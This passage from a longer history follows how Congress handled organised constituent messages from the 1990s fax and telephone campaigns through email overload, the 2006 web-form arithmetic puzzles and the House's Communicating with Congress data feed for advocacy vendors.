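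Organisations with more money did not need a fax tree. By 1995 a commercial service would fax one page to thousands of places for about the price of a first-class stamp each, according to Reason's *Politics* (1995). Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, used such services to reach local activists and journalists. It also faxed talk-show hosts, who could repeat an alert to their audiences. On 19 May 1994 Gun Owners of America faxed an alert asking people to press Dole to filibuster any bill containing a gun ban. The group said his office was soon "bombarded with phone calls and faxes".

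Faxing also made it harder to tell who was behind a protest. *Texas Politics and the Fax Revolution*, a study of the state's parties, campaigns and lobbyists, found that faxing let centralised organisations appear decentralised and let decentralised ones act together. A legislator who received 200 faxes from 200 different machines could no longer use a shared postmark to trace them to an organiser.

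### The home-schoolers and H.R. 6, 1994

In February 1994 the House was about to vote on H.R. 6, a $12.4 billion education bill. George Miller, a California Democrat, had added a clause about teachers' qualifications. From July 1998, states that took the money would have to make local education agencies certify that every full-time teacher in schools "under the jurisdiction of the agency" had a qualification in the subject they taught.

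Michael Farris, president of the Home School Legal Defense Association, thought this could cover parents who taught their own children. He explained why on 15 February in *Congress Will Require Home Schoolers To Be Certified Teachers*. The bill's definition of a school included the word "nonprofit", which was missing from the existing law, and Farris thought this extended it to private education. Because most states made home-schooling parents submit information to a public school agency, he reasoned, local officials could decide that a home was a school under that agency's jurisdiction and that the parent needed a certificate in every secondary subject. He wrote in the headline that Congress would require this, but in the text he wrote that the clause "may be interpreted" that way, and that if it passed, his association would argue that it applied only to public schools.

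The association contacted 150 state and regional groups, which used phone trees to ask an estimated 900,000 parents to call their representatives, according to Christianity Today's *Home Schooling* (1994). Christian radio and television also spread the word. The magazine put the result at 500,000 to a million calls in eight days, or between 1,150 and 2,300 per House office. Even the lower figure would mean that more than half of the parents called once, so the total must include many repeat callers and radio listeners, or else it is too high.

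In *Federal File* (1994), Pitsch and Schnaiberg of Education Week reported that callers had virtually shut down several offices at times, and that one office received as many as 80 calls an hour. Some parents camped out in the offices. Others took copies of the 1,000-page bill until the House's supply of 1,500 ran out. Miller's office turned on an answering machine with a message that he regretted "any misunderstanding" and would be happy to support changes protecting home-schooling.

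On 24 February the House voted 424 to 1 to remove the clause, with Miller casting the only vote against. It then voted 374 to 53 for an amendment by Dick Armey, a Texas Republican, stating that nothing in the bill affected home schools. According to a participant's account in Chronicles, conservative lobbyists began using "H.R. 6" as a verb, in jokes along the lines of "Do you want us to H.R. 6 you again?"

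### The telecommunications telegrams, 1995

The following year, Congress was rewriting the communications laws. The House bill would have let the regional telephone companies, known as the Baby Bells, sell long-distance service. The long-distance companies opposed the bill and formed the Competitive Long Distance Coalition under Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader. That summer, members of Congress received plastic bags stuffed with thousands of telegrams against the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Reform Bill Prompts a Frenzy of Lobbying*.

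Some offices contacted the people whose names were on the letters. On 4 August, the day the House passed the bill, Bob Wise, a West Virginia Democrat, told the House about his office's check. He held up 550 letters that had arrived within a few days, all on one side. His staff had contacted 15 of the supposed senders. Eight did not know their names were on a letter, three were dead, and only four knew about it (Congressional Record, 1995).

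Wise concluded that about two-thirds of the 550 people might never have contacted him. In his own sample, the figure was 11 of 15, or 73%. He did not say whether his staff chose the names at random. If they did, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92%, and even the low end would mean some 250 false letters. Fifteen enquiries were therefore enough to show that counting the letters was not a reliable way to measure constituents' opinions, but too few to measure the fraud precisely. Wise still voted against the bill, because he feared that it would raise cable television rates in rural areas.

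In September the long-distance companies admitted that as many as half of their 500,000 messages to Congress were bogus. Baker wrote to Speaker Newt Gingrich that a telemarketing subcontractor, NTS Marketing of Lynchburg, Virginia, had generated "a large number" of telegrams without the permission of the people named on them. He called the coalition an unwitting victim. The Los Angeles Times article *Firm Blamed for Bogus Telegrams to Congress* reported that NTS did not immediately return calls. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, replied that people were making a great deal of money "in an elaborate game to con members of Congress".

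If the admission was accurate, up to 250,000 messages were false, compared with the 1,300 proven false from Warren in 1935. Residency checks were again little help, and offices found the fraud by asking the people named as senders. The scandal did not decide the fate of the bill, which became law in February 1996 and let the Baby Bells into the long-distance market under certain conditions.

### Why members gave way in 1983 and 1994

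Most members recognised that the bankers' coupons and the home-schoolers' calls were organised. Senator John Melcher of Montana was a partial exception, saying of his state's bankers, "They can't get people to write that many letters." Dole and Rostenkowski knew who had organised the mail but still lost the votes by enormous margins.

One reason was that every member had banks and depositors at home, so nobody could dismiss the mail as another district's problem. There were far fewer home-schoolers. Spread evenly, 900,000 parents make about 2,070 per House district, well under 1% of the residents. But almost every district had some, and they were very determined. Dialling a jammed switchboard until somebody answers takes more effort than posting a coupon, and the callers believed that they might lose the right to teach their own children. A member could reasonably assume that many of them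 would remember the vote at the November election.

The coupons were weaker evidence of anger, since clipping one took almost no effort. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota, who sided with Dole, nevertheless thought the public's fear was real, especially in a recession, and that the banks had played on it. Some of the fear was mistaken, because most elderly people and small savers were exempt if they filed a form. Ignoring it was still risky, because voters who wrongly believed a senator had taxed their savings could vote against that senator.

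Members also had little to lose by giving way. In 1994 they gave up almost nothing, because Miller denied that the clause covered home-schoolers in the first place, and the House could drop it and keep the rest of the bill. On the day before the vote, Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, promised to amend language that "could be interpreted" to cover home-schoolers, in a press release titled *Actuality of U.S. Rep. Nick Rahall on H.R. 6* (1994). In 1983 giving way stood to cost the Treasury billions, but the loss fell on taxpayers in general, and few of them would notice it or write in about it.

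Campaigns did worse when members had something to lose by backing down. Opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement, led by Ralph Nader on the left, Pat Buchanan on the right and Ross Perot in the centre, used talk radio and faxes in 1993 and still lost to a president who wanted the deal. In the telecommunications fight, every concession to the long-distance companies came at the expense of the Baby Bells, who were lobbying just as hard. A Dingell aide called it "a fight between the rich and the very wealthy". The writer Jonathan Rauch told Reason that the new groups had been most effective at stopping legislation, and the bankers and home-schoolers had both been trying to stop a measure.

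How much Congress had to give up to meet the demands therefore explains these results better than the volume of mail does. But the evidence comes from only a few famous campaigns, and it is uncertain what Congress would have done without them. For example, all 15 Republicans on the House education committee had voted to exempt home schools before the phone trees started.

### How offices kept up

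Some legislative offices automated their replies before they used computers. Starting in the early 1960s, the staff of Senator Harrison Williams of New Jersey answered mail on legislation with "robo" letters, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *Robo Form Letters*, a guide to his papers. These were standard texts that a machine typed over and over. In August 1975 the Senate tested a computer for answering mail in one senator's office, and in May 1977 it hired a company to run a shared correspondence system. Seventy-five of the 100 senators were using it by 1980.

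According to the auditors, staff answered mail on legislation by choosing paragraphs from a library of prepared text, which the computer assembled into a reply. Producing the letter also updated the mailing list and an index of who had written about what. Senator William Cohen of Maine used such a system from 1979 to 1996, and the University of Maine's *Senate Correspondence* describes the results as "many similar, but individualized letters". Many offices signed the letters with a machine that moves a pen to reproduce the member's signature.

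This suited organised campaigns well. The central printers could turn out 5,000 one-page letters in 2.2 hours, against 23.6 hours for the fastest machine an office could run itself. Senate offices sending 10,000 to 20,000 letters a month on the shared system paid an average of $1.11 for each, while those sending 3,000 to 5,000 paid $2.07. Answering mail in batches therefore became cheaper as the letters became more alike. However, 61% of users rated the print quality as fair or worse, and some senators preferred slower machines because they wanted to give constituents more individual answers. *You can bank on it*, a 1983 Commonweal article, described the banks' computers sending letters through their customers, while House and Senate computers sent back an equal number.

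The system also printed reports on which issues people were writing about. These let an office count its mail without anyone reading it closely, and the counts could be badly wrong. In 1986 the liquor industry ran newspaper advertisements with coupons opposing higher taxes on spirits. Bentsen's office received 190, and a third of the senders had altered the text to support the tax. An aide who sorted the coupons by appearance would have counted all 190 as opposed, though about 63 were in favor.

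Some offices stopped sending replies when they became too expensive. In 1983 Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana bought newspaper advertisements to tell constituents that he could not individually answer all their mail on withholding. By 1993 some offices no longer replied to postcards or to people who signed petitions, according to Jim McAvoy, a lobbyist quoted in Holmes Report's *Politicians know the difference between grassroots astroturf* (1993). As a congressional aide, McAvoy had replied to everyone who signed a trade association's petition. Staff also tested callers by talking to them, and often found that they did not understand the issue at all.

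Telephones and fax machines raised a different problem, because a flood of calls or faxes could block everyone else. Miller's answering machine dealt with this by taking no calls, which also shut out constituents with other business. An office could also switch off its fax machine or leave faxes out of its records. Some offices still leave them out, and in a later survey only 65% logged even personalised faxes, according to LegBranch.

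Staff still favoured messages that took effort. In May 1993 Western Union surveyed 79 congressional staffers, and 80% gave personal letters "great importance". *To Get Congress's Ear, Write Don't Call* (Gugliotta, 1993), in the Washington Post, quoted one as saying that if people write, "it means they haven't been incited". Western Union sold written messages, so it had an interest in that answer, and the telegrams of 1995 soon showed how unreliable that assumption was. A 1995 address book for activists, distributed by Project Gutenberg (1995), ranked letters first, followed by faxes, phone calls and emails.

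Lobbying firms priced their work accordingly. Bonner & Associates, which ran 300 telephone lines and kept databases of people in every state, sorted by the issues that interested them, charged by results. According to Holmes Report, clients paid between $350 and $500 for each "community leader" who wrote or phoned, and much less for an ordinary citizen. In 1993, $350 would have paid the postage on more than 1,800 postcards. Clients who paid these prices evidently agreed with the staff that a postcard was worth far less than a personal letter or call. The firm also supplied talking points and sometimes scripts, so even a personal letter from a prominent constituent could be organised mail.

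People who wrote without prompting got much the same treatment as everyone else. Hope and Frank Scrogin of Corvallis, Oregon, sent their representatives about a letter a month, mostly by hand. In *Writing to Congress*, a letter to the Christian Science Monitor in July 1995, they complained that the replies were often "evasive, generalized, and bland".

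## Email and the discount on form messages, 1995 to 2005

In June 1993 the House announced a pilot programme that let constituents email their representatives. Members answered by post, according to *E-mail Me*, a timeline of the House's early steps online, and few House offices had email accounts before 1995. Sending an email cost constituents nothing, and organisers who put a form message on a website didn't have to pay for printing or postage.

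Congressional offices received only a few dozen emails a week until President Bill Clinton's impeachment. During one week of the proceedings in January 1999, House offices received up to 1,000 messages a day and Senate offices up to 10,000, according to Government Executive's *E-mail is overwhelming Congressional offices* (2001). The Senate's email system fell hours and then days behind. The Christian Science Monitor's *Political expression on the Internet bumps into special-interest gridlock* reported that officials turned off automatic replies and urged staff to fax critical documents. The next surge came with the disputed presidential election of 2000. The House received about 4 million emails that August, according to *E-mail bloat*, and 7 million in December, during the recount.

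Several dozen members of Congress shut down their public email addresses, according to CBS News' *Unequally Wired*. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas did not open one because, his press secretary said, people who emailed wanted an email back and the office could not handle the potential volume. OMB Watch, a research and advocacy group, surveyed 37 offices that did accept email and found that staff took personal letters sent by post most seriously, followed by visits and telephone calls, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Report Says Charities' E-Mail Is Unlikely to Sway Congress* (1999).

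### The overload report of 2001

*E-mail Overload in Congress*, published in March 2001 by the Congressional Management Foundation and George Washington University with funding from the Pew Charitable Trusts, estimated that Congress received 80 million emails in 2000. House offices received up to 8,000 a month and some Senate offices 55,000. Press accounts disagreed about the trend. Nextgov's *Congress awash in e-mail* (2001) gave 48 million as the total for 1999, but the Los Angeles Times' *They’ve Got Mail but Can’t Answer It* gave the same number as the House's share in 2000. Figures the House supplied later match the Los Angeles Times' account.

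Most of these emails came from people outside the member's district or state, and offices ignored them, as they had always ignored letters from non-residents. Email made the problem worse because one person could write to all 535 members as easily as to one, and an email address, unlike a postmark, doesn't show where the sender lives. Many outsiders had a sensible reason to write, such as a senator's leading role on an issue. Rick Shapiro, the foundation's director, said in *Congress and E-Mail* (2001), from the radio programme On the Media, that they got no answer and were frustrated.

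The programme had run its own test, emailing a one-line request to support a ban on bear traps to every senator except one who took no email and 30 who said they replied only to constituents. Of the 69 senators, 30 responded, some a week later. None mentioned bear traps, and almost all said they would reply only by post. The test partly measured how senators treated non-residents, since the programme could have been a constituent of at most two of them, but it also shows how little a sender could learn from an automatic acknowledgement.

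Almost half of the 535 offices already owned software that could sort emails and suggest a form reply, but fewer than 10% used it. Offices took about three weeks to answer an email, while the fastest took less than four days. In one week of hearings on Napster, a music-sharing service, Senator Patrick Leahy's office replied to about 50,000 people who had emailed. The foundation urged offices to install filters, write down their rules for answering and replace open addresses with web forms. It also wanted organisers to adopt a code of conduct. In the Center for Effective Government's *Congressional Attitudes Towards Constituent E-mail* (2002), OMB Watch objected that software able to sort messages by sender could also block some senders altogether.

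By August 2002 the foundation thought Congress was coping better, though its update drew on interviews in only 12 offices. Route Fifty's *Report finds congressional members doing a better job of managing e-mail* (2002) reported that growth in email was levelling off. Growth did level off briefly in the House, but the Senate's email more than doubled over the next two years.

### Four times the mail and the same staff

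Fitch and Goldschmidt (2005), in *Communicating with Congress*, gave the foundation's fullest account of how email had affected offices. In January 2004 they held focus groups with chiefs of staff, legislative directors, Senate correspondence managers and systems administrators. Four online surveys between August 2004 and May 2005 drew answers from 99 House chiefs of staff, 187 House correspondence staff in 104 offices, 29 senior Senate managers and 25 Senate office managers. They also interviewed 18 aides and obtained counts from the correspondence systems of 14 House and five Senate offices.

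Fitch and Goldschmidt acknowledged that none of these methods produced representative data. Fewer than three offices in ten answered any one survey, House chiefs of staff picked which of their correspondence staff took part, and the interviewees had volunteered. The same themes came up everywhere, which reassured them. But all of the evidence came from aides willing to talk about mail, who could agree with one another and still differ from their colleagues.

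The totals came from House and Senate administrators, in millions of messages:

| Year | House post | House email | Senate post | Senate email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14.8 | 48.0 | 16.8 | 26.3 | 105.9 |
| 2001 | 13.8 | 85.5 | 17.9 | 32.1 | 149.3 |
| 2002 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 154.3 |
| 2003 | 12.7 | 92.6 | 16.5 | 58.0 | 179.8 |
| 2004 | 10.4 | 99.1 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 200.4 |

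Congress received a little over 50 million messages in 1995, about what GAO auditors reported for 1976. After two decades with little net growth, volume roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2004, and email accounted for all of the increase. The 1995 figure is less certain than the 2004 figure because the House began counting emails only in 1998 and the Senate in 1999, and earlier figures are estimates. The round numbers for Senate email after 2001 look like estimates too.

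Nextgov's *Congress e-mail volume soars* (2001) linked that year's 50% rise in email to the anthrax letters of the autumn, which delayed the post and made staff nervous about envelopes. The letters can explain only part of the rise, since they arrived in the last quarter and the Senate's post kept rising in 2002. The Senate's post fell by more than half in 2004.

The national totals also overstate how much constituents sent, because they include every message that reached Congress. The House received 109 million messages in 2004, or about 250,000 for each of its 435 members. The 14 House offices that opened their databases had logged between 10,000 and 44,000 each, with an average of about 28,000. The difference must include commercial spam, mail from non-residents and messages that staff never logged. The 200 million total is therefore a poor measure of the offices' work, but they were right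 to feel that the work was growing quickly. Between 2002 and 2004, the mail logged in those 14 offices rose by 75%, while the House total rose by 18%.

Congress had answered the previous surge by hiring. According to Brookings' *Staffs of Members of the House and Senate, 1891* (2017), members' personal staff rose from 5,804 in 1967 to 10,660 in 1979, but numbered 10,429 in 2004. Fitch and Goldschmidt attributed the halt in hiring to voters' dislike of Congress spending money on itself and to a lack of space in the office buildings. Meanwhile, the average House district gained more than 74,000 people during the 1990s, and the number of organisations lobbying the House rose by 52% between 1998 and 2003.

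An average House office had 15 staff, nine of them in Washington, and about three-quarters of the Washington staff worked on mail at least part of the time. Among managers, 73% said their offices spent more time on constituents' messages than two years before, and 49% said they had moved resources from other priorities. One House legislative director complained of "losing sight of the important letters that come in" because of the messages people sent by clicking a button.

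### Why offices printed emails and posted the replies

Email could have saved offices most of the work of handling a letter, from typing the address to stamping the reply, but many offices printed each email, filed the paper by hand and posted an answer. In early 2001 about 90% of offices were more likely to answer email by post than by email, and by the summer of 2002 this was still true of about 75% of House members, according to Nextgov's *Congress improves e-mail management* (2002). In the 2005 study only 17% of House offices and 38% of Senate offices answered every email with an email.

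The reason staff gave most often was that someone might alter a member's email and forward it, making the member appear to hold a position he or she did not. Staff had expressed the same fear in 2001, when one senator's office told On the Media that security constraints prevented it from replying. A signed letter on official paper seemed safer. The foundation had looked for a case in which an altered email caused a member political trouble and had found none in four years. It had heard that people forwarded members' emails to friends, often with approving notes.

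One legislative director who wanted to stop sending paper replies estimated 200 messages a day at 37 cents postage each. That is $74 a day, or about $18,500 over 250 working days, not counting envelopes and the time spent stuffing them. After the anthrax attacks, the authorities also tested and decontaminated incoming mail, so constituents' letters took at least a week longer to reach the office.

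Replies took longest when the office had no suitable text already written. Among House correspondence staff, 86% said they answered a letter within three weeks if a suitable reply existed, while 54% said it took longer than three weeks if somebody had to write a new one. The figures for email were almost the same. Form messages were the quickest to answer because offices could batch them, while constituents with unusual questions waited longer. Representative Christopher Shays of Connecticut said in Boston University's *Internet Facilitates a Deluge of Mail to Congress* that some letters took weeks or months because they asked such difficult questions.

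Offices were slow to stop replying on paper. In interviews by the Congressional Institute (2007), they were still split over whether to answer email by email, although most now handled 1,000 to 2,000 messages a week.

### How large the discount was

Fitch and Goldschmidt asked staff how much various "advocacy strategies" might influence their member on an issue the member had not firmly decided. About 335 people answered each question, except the one on faxes, which 209 answered.

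| Contact with the Washington office | A lot | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by a constituent | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Individualised letter | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| Individualised email | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| Individualised fax | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Phone call | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Visit by a lobbyist | 15% | 77% | 7% |
| Form letter | 3% | 62% | 35% |
| Form email | 3% | 60% | 37% |
| Form fax | 3% | 54% | 43% |

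Staff were about fifteen times as likely to credit an individualised letter with a lot of influence as a form letter, though 65% thought form letters had at least some influence. Email had nearly caught up with paper since the OMB Watch survey, and the text of a message mattered much more than the channel. The share of staff who credited individualised letters with a lot of influence was ten percentage points higher than the share for individualised emails, and 41 points higher than the share for form letters.

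The figures don't show how many form letters carried the same weight as one individual letter. The question did not specify how many messages a "strategy" involved, so one respondent may have pictured a single form letter and another a campaign of 5,000. "Some" influence could mean a line in the weekly mail report or a changed vote. One House correspondence staffer said that a hundred form letters had less direct value than one thoughtful letter from the district. Senator Kefauver had used the same ratio half a century earlier.

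In a House aide's version of the costly-signal argument, a personal message works "because the recipient knows that the author was truly motivated by the issue". But a message needed little personal content to count. Fitch and Goldschmidt advised that even one relevant sentence in a form letter conveyed something of the sender's feelings, and some offices that ignored form letters would answer one that showed any trace of a real person. Among staff who handled mail, 94% wanted to hear how a bill would affect the district or state, 89% wanted the writer's reasons and 68% a personal story. But 98% wanted the bill's number or title, which a form message supplies more reliably than most individuals do.

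Phone calls scored lower than the effort of making one would suggest, probably because organisers had learned to remove that effort. An operator called people at home, asked whether they would like to speak to their representative and connected them. Many of these callers did not know what to say, and some asked the aide why the office had called them.

These are again staff opinions, and aides who want thoughtful letters have a motive to report that such letters work. Researchers later tested influence by experiment. The figures Abernathy reproduces come from the foundation's repeat survey of late 2010, which shows how much the answers can change. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Communicating with Congress* (2011), only 20% of staff said individualised letters had a lot of influence, and 1% said the same of form letters. By then the top answer on the scale read "a lot of positive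 influence", which may account for part of the fall. The ranking of the types of contact hardly changed, and it is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Which messages got an answer

What offices did with each kind of message is a better guide than opinions about influence, although the evidence is again what staff reported. The 2005 survey asked how offices processed messages that agreed with the member's position:

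| Message | House staff: we reply | Senate offices: reply | Senate offices: count only | Senate offices: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualised letter | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Individualised email | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Individualised fax | 97% | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Form letter | 95% | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Form email | 91% | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Form fax | 83% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Form postcard or telegram | 78% | 24% | 40% | 36% |

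House offices answered almost everything. Between 3% and 9% of their staff said they neither counted nor answered a given type of form message. Senate offices often left form messages unanswered and did not even count many of them. The sample included only 25 Senate offices, so the 36% that ignored postcards were nine offices and the 16% that ignored form emails were four. A larger sample could change these figures considerably, but probably not enough to close the gap with the House.

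Volume explains much of it. If a message takes five minutes to read, log and answer, the average House office in the sample, with 28,000 messages a year, needs a little more than nine hours of work per working day, which one or two people can do. One large-state senator's office logged 1,462,974 messages in 2004, or about 5,850 per working day. At five minutes each, handling them would take 61 people working full-time, but the average senator employed 35 people in total. Such an office had to automate its mail or ignore much of it. Two of the five Senate offices that supplied data received fewer than 67,000 messages, and one of them received fewer than many House offices do in a heavy year.

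A person who signed the same postcard to a representative and two senators might therefore get one reply and influence only one of the three offices' tallies, with no warning of this on the card. Fitch and Goldschmidt suggested that offices publish their rules on what they answer, as some already did. They published no equivalent figures for messages that disagreed with the member, so it is unclear whether offices discounted opponents more heavily than supporters.

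Some Senate offices discounted faxes for their format alone. Seven of the 25 neither counted nor answered an individualised fax, although every one of them replied to the same words in a letter or an email. Staff disliked faxes because they had to retype the name, address and issue from each sheet, and mass faxes used up toner and paper. Software copied the name and address from correctly formatted form emails into the database. This is why twice as many Senate offices replied to form emails (64%) as to form faxes (32%).

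Organisers often chose faxes because an office could filter emails automatically and never look at them, but could not overlook a heap of paper. Staff hated faxes for the same reasons. Web pages where supporters clicked to send a message therefore produced faxes, postcards and even telegrams as well as emails. As a compromise, a Senate mail manager proposed delivering two cases of paper with a CD-ROM of the same messages on top. Some groups went further and tried to shut an office down with sheer volume. Staff said this got their attention but damaged the group's standing with them.

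### Did the senders know?

Staff discounted form messages mainly because many believed that the people named on them had not sent them. Fitch and Goldschmidt asked 341 staff whether most campaigns of identical messages went out "without the constituent's knowledge or approval". Half agreed, 15% of them strongly, while a quarter disagreed and a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed. Several thought that groups simply generated letters from their membership lists. One correspondence aide said that the office replied only to real people, not to databases.

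After the bogus telegrams of 1995, staff had reason to be suspicious of form messages. By 2004, however, the foundation's early enquiries suggested that most were authentic, or at least that the person had consented at some stage. Many staff seemed to have generalized from a few cases in which the office wrote back and the constituent denied, or did not remember, having written.

A hypothetical case shows how an office could make this mistake in good faith. It replies to 2,000 people who sent a form email. Forty have forgotten sending it, and ten of those call to ask why the member has written to them. The 1,960 who remember have no reason to call about it, so the office hears ten denials and no confirmations, even though 98% of the senders remember writing. Bob Wise's staff avoided this mistake in 1995 because they chose whom to contact.

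Some practices made it unclear whether constituents had consented to messages sent in their names. A few groups treated one signature on an online petition as permission to send repeated emails or faxes. A single click could produce an email, a fax and a postcard, and a ticked box in a newsletter could produce several identical letters over the following months. Offices usually counted such duplicates as one message, but staff first had to find them. Other groups held messages back and released them all at once, so a constituent might well deny having written a message that arrived months after they ticked a box. Fitch and Goldschmidt considered these practices exceptions.

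They gave no numbers for that conclusion and called the research behind it preliminary. Goldschmidt sounded less certain in Nextgov's *Your inbox is full* (2005), saying it was "not clear" whether groups generated messages from lists without people's knowledge. The study's sponsors also had an interest in Congress trusting organised mail. They included Capitol Advantage, which sold advocacy software, the BlueCross BlueShield Association, Chevron, the National Association of Realtors and AARP, the lobby for older people. But the study's main advice was to send fewer form messages, which would not have pleased a sponsor who wanted only reassurance.

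Later evidence supports the foundation's view but does not prove it. In 2008 the foundation commissioned a survey of more than 10,000 citizens. Most of those who had contacted Congress said that a third party, usually an interest group, had asked them to, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How the Internet Has Changed Citizen Engagement*. These respondents knew they had contacted Congress, so their answers could not identify people whose names a group had used without their knowledge.

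One House mail manager told the foundation that when aides disagreed about whether to answer form letters, the office looked into its own mail. "We found that people were actually taking action," the manager said, and the office decided that the letters were worth answering. Most staff wanted others to provide such evidence. In the survey, 92% wanted to know which organisation was behind a campaign, 89% wanted a way to distinguish messages generated from lists from those people had sent themselves, and 76% wanted groups to send constituents copies of the messages sent in their names.

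When the foundation asked about consent again in late 2010, 53% of staff still agreed that most campaigns of identical messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval, and 22% disagreed. Over the same six years, the share who thought advocacy campaigns were good for democracy fell from 53% to 35%.

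## Web forms, address checks and a shared data feed, 2006 to 2025

An email address does not show where its owner lives, so most congressional offices replaced their public email addresses with contact forms on members' websites. The forms required a full name, home address and email address. The House also ran a shared form, Write Your Rep, which used the visitor's state and ZIP code to find the right representative. The forms automated the residency check and delivered names and addresses in separate fields, so staff did not have to retype them.

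The address check was weak because a form can confirm that an address is in the district but not that the writer lives there. By 2008, some activist websites were advising readers to look up the ZIP code of the member's local office and enter that.

Web forms did not reduce the volume either. Congress received 313 million emails in 2006, up from about 182 million two years earlier, according to Roll Call's *E-mails Flooding Into Members' Offices*. Companies that sold advocacy software had written programs to fill in the forms. A supporter entered a name, address and message once on a group's website, and the program copied them into each member's form and submitted it. Roll Call's *E-mail Overloads Hill Offices* reported that the email system of Mike Honda, who represented part of Silicon Valley, was crashing every week.

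### The arithmetic puzzles of 2006

In 2006 the House's Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the chamber's technology and business services, offered members an "enhancement" to Write Your Rep. It was a "logic puzzle" that visitors had to solve before the form would send their comment (Adams, 2006, *Congress Says Send Money, Not Your Opinion*). One question was "What is the sum of 7 plus one". Another listed three digits and asked for the first. By mid-June about 60 members of Congress were using it (Azulay, *Congress's New Anti-spam Measures Confound Interest Groups*).

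According to a notice above the question, some organisations were using automated programs to send messages on behalf of constituents, a practice it called "SPAM". The notice said a correct answer ensured that the message came from a real person.

The House Administration Committee counted 8,262 visits on one day and 1,568 messages sent, or 19%, according to a statement by the ACLU, the civil liberties group. The puzzle stopped a lot of traffic, but the count doesn't show how many of the other 6,694 visits were programs that failed it and how many were people who gave up. Some visitors must also have left without writing before the puzzle was introduced, and nobody published a figure for an ordinary day to compare.

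On 19 June more than 100 organisations asked members of Congress to switch it off. Consumers Union's *100 groups to Congress* (2006) reproduces their letter in full. The signers included the ACLU and the American Conservative Union, NARAL Pro-Choice America and the American Family Association, MoveOn.org and RightMarch.com. They faxed the letter, according to *'Captchas' are not for Congress* (2006), a post on an advocate's blog, Getting the Message Out.

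The groups argued that their messages were not spam, because an individual had chosen to send each one. They also argued that accepting mail from people acting alone while blocking it from people acting together raised questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government. Caroline Fredrickson of the ACLU compared the puzzle to the literacy tests that some states once imposed on voters. Grace Markarian of the Humane Society, an animal welfare group, told Roll Call that the sums were easy but that any extra barrier put people off.

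The groups were right to object to the word "spam". Someone who had typed a name and address into the ACLU's website had decided to write, and the notice treated that person's message like one nobody had sent. The groups' constitutional argument was weaker, since anybody could still paste a group's text into the member's own form or mail it. The puzzle only made writing less convenient. On the argument that effort shows how much a writer cares, an office gains from this, because a small nuisance is more likely to deter people who hardly care than people who care a lot. But the puzzle also deterred people who read English poorly, however much they cared, so Fredrickson's comparison had some force.

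Some advocates blamed their own side. Gavin Clabaugh wrote on the blog of the Nonprofit Technology Enterprise Network that groups had made messages so easy to send that the channel had become worthless.

### How the software adapted

Capitol Advantage, which sold advocacy software, had a workaround before the letter went out. Its program showed the supporter the puzzle on the group's own page and passed the answer to the member's form. The program could not solve the puzzle itself, so the test still showed that a person was present, as promised in the notice. But that person could still send a form message to several members from one page, which was what had annoyed the staff. Other groups bypassed the puzzle, and some offices responded by blocking the internet addresses that the messages came from.

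Software companies then sold services that kept up with the forms. Rally Congress' *Frequently Asked Questions* told customers that all but a couple of members now used web forms, that its software connected to each one, and that its employees checked deliveries daily and resubmitted messages that had not arrived. Offices also used the forms to collect information from organisers. According to Blackbaud's *Configure Default Contact Information for White House and Congressional Web Forms*, a help page for users of its software, congressional forms required the organisation's name and mission and the name, phone number and email address of a contact there.

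Writing programs to fill in the forms was tedious because every office designed its own. The documentation for *congress forms*, a free software library, reproduces one senator's list of topics, in which each choice has a 36-character code. A program that sends the wrong code fails. Groups without money for a commercial service were at a disadvantage, so the EFF, a digital-rights group, published a free description of the forms that any programmer could correct when an office changed something. One of its staff said in Motherboard's *A new open source tool finally makes it easy to mass petition* that anyone would be able to use it to contact Congress.

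The Congressional Management Foundation tried to mediate between congressional staff and advocacy groups. In July 2006 it said neither side was "completely wrong", which irritated the blogger at Getting the Message Out (*Advocates and Congress can move forward together*, 2006). At a forum on 1 October 2007, staff and advocates agreed that email was not working for either side, but they did not agree on what to do about it, according to Center for Effective Government's *Conference Focuses on E-mail Frustration Felt by Congress and Advocacy Groups*. The foundation's *Recommendations for Improving the Democratic Dialogue* set out a new model in 2008.

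One idea was that every campaign message should carry a code identifying the campaign. Critics argued that organisers had a reason to leave the code off, because it would make their mail easy for staff to count but also to dismiss, while staff might mistake unlabelled mail for individual letters.

### The Communicating with Congress interface

The House built a channel on roughly these lines, the Communicating with Congress interface, through which advocacy software delivers messages in a standard format. U.S. House of Representatives' *Communicating With Congress Level of Service Standards (Advocacy Vendors)* (2013), the first version of the rules, has an approval date of June 2013, though a later list of changes dates it to May, so the service began at about that time. Not everyone switched immediately. The EFF maintained its descriptions of House web forms until 1 January 2017, when it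 stopped because it was now using the interface.

Only companies, which the House calls advocacy vendors, can use the shared data feed. A constituent who wants to write alone must still use the member's web form. According to the House's web page about the service, this separation is meant to keep mass mail from overwhelming individuals' messages. Vendors pay nothing, but they must sign the House's *Communicating with Congress Usage Agreement and Access Application*, which asks about convictions for fraud or forgery, bans from government contracts, and foreign officers or owners. The House can refuse or withdraw access at any time without giving a reason.

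Fireside's *How does the CWC Black Box work?*, a guide by a company that sells correspondence systems, describes how a constituent's message reaches a House office. The constituent fills in a form on the website of an organisation such as AARP. The form goes to the organisation's vendor, which works out the congressional district from the postal address, converts the message to the standard format and sends it to the House. The House's computer uses the district to find the right office and forwards the message to an address reserved for this purpose. The office's correspondence system then checks the postal address again. If the address is invalid or belongs to another district, Fireside sends a failure notice back to the organisation. Otherwise the message appears in the office's inbox for staff to log.

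Each message contains the sender's name, postal address, phone number and email address, plus one number that identifies the vendor and another that identifies the campaign. The format also has fields for the organisation, the bill, and whether the sender is for or against it, and keeps the organisation's text separate from anything the sender adds.

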